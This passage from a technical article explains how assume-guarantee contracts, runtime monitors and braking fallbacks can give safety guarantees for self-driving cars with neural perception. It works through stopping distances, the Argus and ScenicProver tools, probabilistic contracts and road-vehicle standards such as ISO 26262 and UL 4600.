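If the controller and vehicle are safe whenever *A* holds, and perception always satisfies *A*, the whole system is safe. The researchers compute the weakest such *A*, which rules out no perception network that would be safe. Pacti has a similar operation, the quotient, that calculates a missing component's contract from the contracts of the whole system and the existing part.

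In the example, an aircraft follows the centre line of a taxiway, and a network estimates its sideways offset and heading from a camera image. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. The algorithm models the controller and the aircraft as a finite set of states, marks the unsafe ones, and works backwards to find the sequences of estimates that could lead to them. The assumption rules out exactly these sequences.

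The resulting assumption allows some inaccurate estimates. There are nine possible estimates, from three ranges of offset and three of heading. When the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to one side and heading further out by more than 11.66 degrees, three of the nine are acceptable, including two that are wrong. All three make the controller turn back towards the line. The method also scaled to 303 possible estimates, for which it reduced a model with 92,709 states to an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds.

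Păsăreanu and colleagues then used the assumption as a monitor that stops the system when the estimates violate it. Because the true position is unknown while the aircraft moves, they derived a stricter version that refers only to the estimates. A model checker confirmed that the aircraft never becomes unsafe with this monitor. But the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 1 as the time horizon grows, though more slowly with a more accurate network. An aircraft can usually stop safely on a taxiway, whereas a car on a motorway often can't.

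The assumption is about the network's estimates, so the method still needs an output from the network. That output can be something other than an estimate of the surroundings. If a network outputs a plan, the same reasoning leads to a requirement on the plan.

### A contract on the plan

In this version, the driving model has no contract of its own. A monitor checks each plan before the car follows it, and a fallback brakes if the monitor rejects the plan. The car's stopping distance at speed *v*, written *D*(*v*), is the distance it covers during the delay before braking plus its braking distance. The delay includes the time between two checks. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, *D*(*v*) is 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres.

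| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monitor | Its perception reports every stationary obstacle in the car's path by 26.25 m | It accepts a plan only if the car will still be able to stop at the next check |
| Fallback | It takes over while the obstacle is at least *D*(*v*) away, and the brakes deliver 6 m/s² within 0.5 s | The car stops before the obstacle |
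| Whole car, up to 15 m/s | The monitor's perception and the brakes work as stated | The car does not hit a stationary obstacle |

The proof goes from one check to the next. Suppose the obstacle is at least *D*(*v*) away at one check. If the plan keeps it at least *D*(*v*) away until the next check, the car follows the plan. If not, the fallback brakes at once, while the distance is still enough to avoid the obstacle. In both cases the car can still avoid the obstacle at the next check, and so at every later one. The proof doesn't depend on the driving model, so engineers can retrain the model without redoing the proof.

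The guarantee fails quickly if the monitor's assumption does.

| Obstacle first reported at | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 26.25 m | The car just stops |
| 25 m | 3.9 m/s |
| 20 m | 8.7 m/s |
| 15 m | 11.6 m/s |

The assumption about perception has therefore moved from the driving model to the monitor, where it is narrower. A requirement to report every pedestrian within 50 metres in any direction covers about 7,850 square metres. For stationary obstacles, the monitor has to cover only about 75 square metres, a strip 26.25 metres long and about 2.85 metres wide, which allows half a metre on each side of the car. The monitor also does not need to classify what it finds there, estimate its speed or predict its motion, so a simple check such as the lidar test in *Certified Control* could support the assumption. Testers can test the assumption by driving towards obstacles and recording when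 the monitor first reports them.

Argus is a working example of the arrangement, and its stated guarantee shows where the assumption has gone. Wang and colleagues base the guarantee on four claims:

- the car starts in a safe state;
- the monitor detects every hazard of the defined kinds, given accurate perception and an accurate model of how vehicles move;
- the fallback keeps the car safe once it is in control;
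- the switch to the fallback takes much less than one frame.

The second claim contains the whole perception problem. The last claim leaves out the wait for four hazardous results, which at this speed adds at least 3 metres to the distance at which the monitor must see an obstacle. Wang and colleagues also attached Argus to Apollo, a modular stack, and report a 114% improvement over Apollo alone. This fits the idea that such a contract does not depend on the driving system's internals.

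### Moving road users, traffic rules and unnecessary stops

The assumption stays narrow only for stationary obstacles. At 15 metres a second, the car needs 3 seconds to stop, and others on the road keep moving during that time. The table gives the area the monitor has to watch if other road users can enter the car's path from either side.

| Road user | Distance covered in 3 seconds | Area to watch |
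|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 0 m | 75 m² |
| Pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s | 4.5 m | 310 m² |
| Cyclist at 5 m/s | 15 m | 860 m² |
| Car crossing at 15 m/s | 45 m | 2,440 m² |

The monitor also needs each road user's speed and direction, and a forecast of their movement. If it assumes that anyone nearby might step into the road, the car brakes for every person on the pavement. If it relies on a forecast instead, the guarantee fails whenever the forecast is wrong. RSS deals with this by assuming limits on how other road users behave. Even if the car stops perfectly, an oncoming car can still hit it.

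Argus's results differ between fixed and moving hazards. With camera perception, the three models still ran between 0.17 and 0.26 stop signs or red lights per kilometre on the Bench2Drive routes, but with perfect perception they ran none on those or the longer routes. The argument held for stop signals, which stay in one place, once its premise was true. It did not hold for collisions, most of which remained even with perfect perception.

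Hidden road users are another problem. When the pedestrian steps out from behind the van, she is 22.7 metres from the front of the car, so a car travelling at 15 metres a second would hit her at about 6.5 metres a second even with a perfect monitor. The contract would need a speed limit that depends on how far the car can see. That limit is 13.8 metres a second for 22.7 metres, and 8.4 metres a second, or about 30 km/h, if someone could appear 10 metres ahead. The monitor would then have to detect places where a person could be hidden, which a check for obstacles in the path does not do.

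Adding traffic rules to the contract brings back more of the perception interface. Without these rules, a car that drives through a red light at an empty junction fulfils the contract, and so does one that uses the wrong lane. For each rule, the monitor needs another output, such as the state of a traffic light, and another assumption about how reliable that output is.

A monitor that rejects every plan also fulfils the contract, because the car never moves, but such a car is useless. Vin and colleagues address this problem in a contract for a drone that flies along a wall. The drone must never come too close to the wall or the ground, but it must move closer whenever it is far enough away. The equivalent for a car is that the monitor must accept a plan when the path is clear. That requires a second assumption, that the monitor's perception doesn't report objects that don't exist.

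The argument also assumes that a stopped car is safe, which is doubtful on a motorway. A fallback that can pull over would make the assumption more plausible, but it would need to detect whether the next lane and the hard shoulder are free.

### Contracts with measured probabilities

No perception system meets its guarantee every time, so a practical contract needs a probability. In ScenicProver, each contract comes with a lower bound *p* on the probability that it holds, and with a confidence *c* in that bound. If a system needs two contracts to hold, Vin and colleagues combine them as

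*p* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 and *c* = *c*₁ · *c*₂

The first formula remains valid even if the two components tend to fail together, because it adds their failure rates. The second requires independent evidence for the two contracts. Suppose tests show, each with 99% confidence, that the monitor reports obstacles in time in 99.9% of encounters and that the fallback stops the car in 99.99%. The combined contract then holds in at least 99.89% of encounters, with about 98% confidence.

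Vin and colleagues demonstrated the tool in simulations of automatic emergency braking behind another car. Three sensors estimate the distance, and the system uses the median. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser sensor's is guaranteed if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, at least two of the three estimates are accurate, so the median is too, whatever the camera's estimate. This proof covered 35% of the simulated situations, and the tool spent all its testing time on the other 65%.

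After eight hours of computing, the tool could show that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% for testing the system as a whole, both at 99.8% confidence. The tool's result after 15 minutes was already better than the eight-hour whole-system result. In the drone example, the figures were 99.81% with the tool and 99.61% for whole-system testing.

These gains depend on the manufacturers' guarantees, which the researchers assumed. They also simulated each sensor by adding errors to the true distance, without running a real perception network. The 94.59% bound is also much too low for a car, because it allows a violation in up to one case in 18. Engineers would need far more tests, or real failure data, to show a rate acceptable on the road.

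The example has a component that outputs a distance, and an end-to-end model has no such component. An engineer could use the same method for a monitor with three independent ways to measure the free distance ahead. Some of the work would remain manual. Pacti's first version handles linear inequalities, which is enough for a fixed limit such as 26.25 metres but not for a stopping distance that grows with the square of the speed. Vin and colleagues had to prove the final step of their braking example by hand.

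### What road-vehicle safety standards require

ScenicProver outputs an assurance case, a structured argument that traces each safety claim to its evidence. Vin and colleagues note that such arguments are common in civil aviation certification. Road-vehicle standards have similar requirements. The four main ones leave the choice of architecture open, and none requires an object list or a formal proof.

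| Standard | Subject | Consequence for a contract on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems | Engineers must show that the monitor, the fallback and the brakes can cope with faults |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, such as perception that works as designed but misses a pedestrian | Engineers must look for conditions that cause misses, and test against criteria set in advance |
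| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Engineers must set safety requirements for the monitor's networks and their training data |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision | The manufacturer must support its claims with evidence and keep checking them once the vehicles are in use |

ISO 26262 contains something close to a contract. A supplier can develop a component without knowing the car it will go into, but has to document the assumptions about its use, and the carmaker has to check that they hold. The standard also allows engineers to assign the strictest safety requirements to a monitor and ordinary quality requirements to the component it supervises, if the two are sufficiently independent. This suits an end-to-end model whose behaviour nobody can prove correct. But the monitor's own perception then has to meet the strictest requirements,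 which is difficult if it is a large neural network. A monitor that reads objects decoded from the driving model would also not be independent enough.

ISO 21448 covers the harder part of the argument, because a monitor can miss an obstacle in fog without having a fault. For each driving condition, the argument needs either evidence that the monitor reports each stationary obstacle by the time the obstacle is 26.25 metres away, or a rule that keeps the car from driving in that condition.

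UL 4600 requires checking the claims in use, which is easier with a numerical assumption. Each time the monitor first reports an obstacle in the car's path, the car can log its speed and the distance to the obstacle, and engineers can count the cases where that distance is less than *D*(*v*). This log omits obstacles that the monitor never reported, so engineers also need a record of the times when the driving model or a human driver braked hard and the monitor had found nothing.
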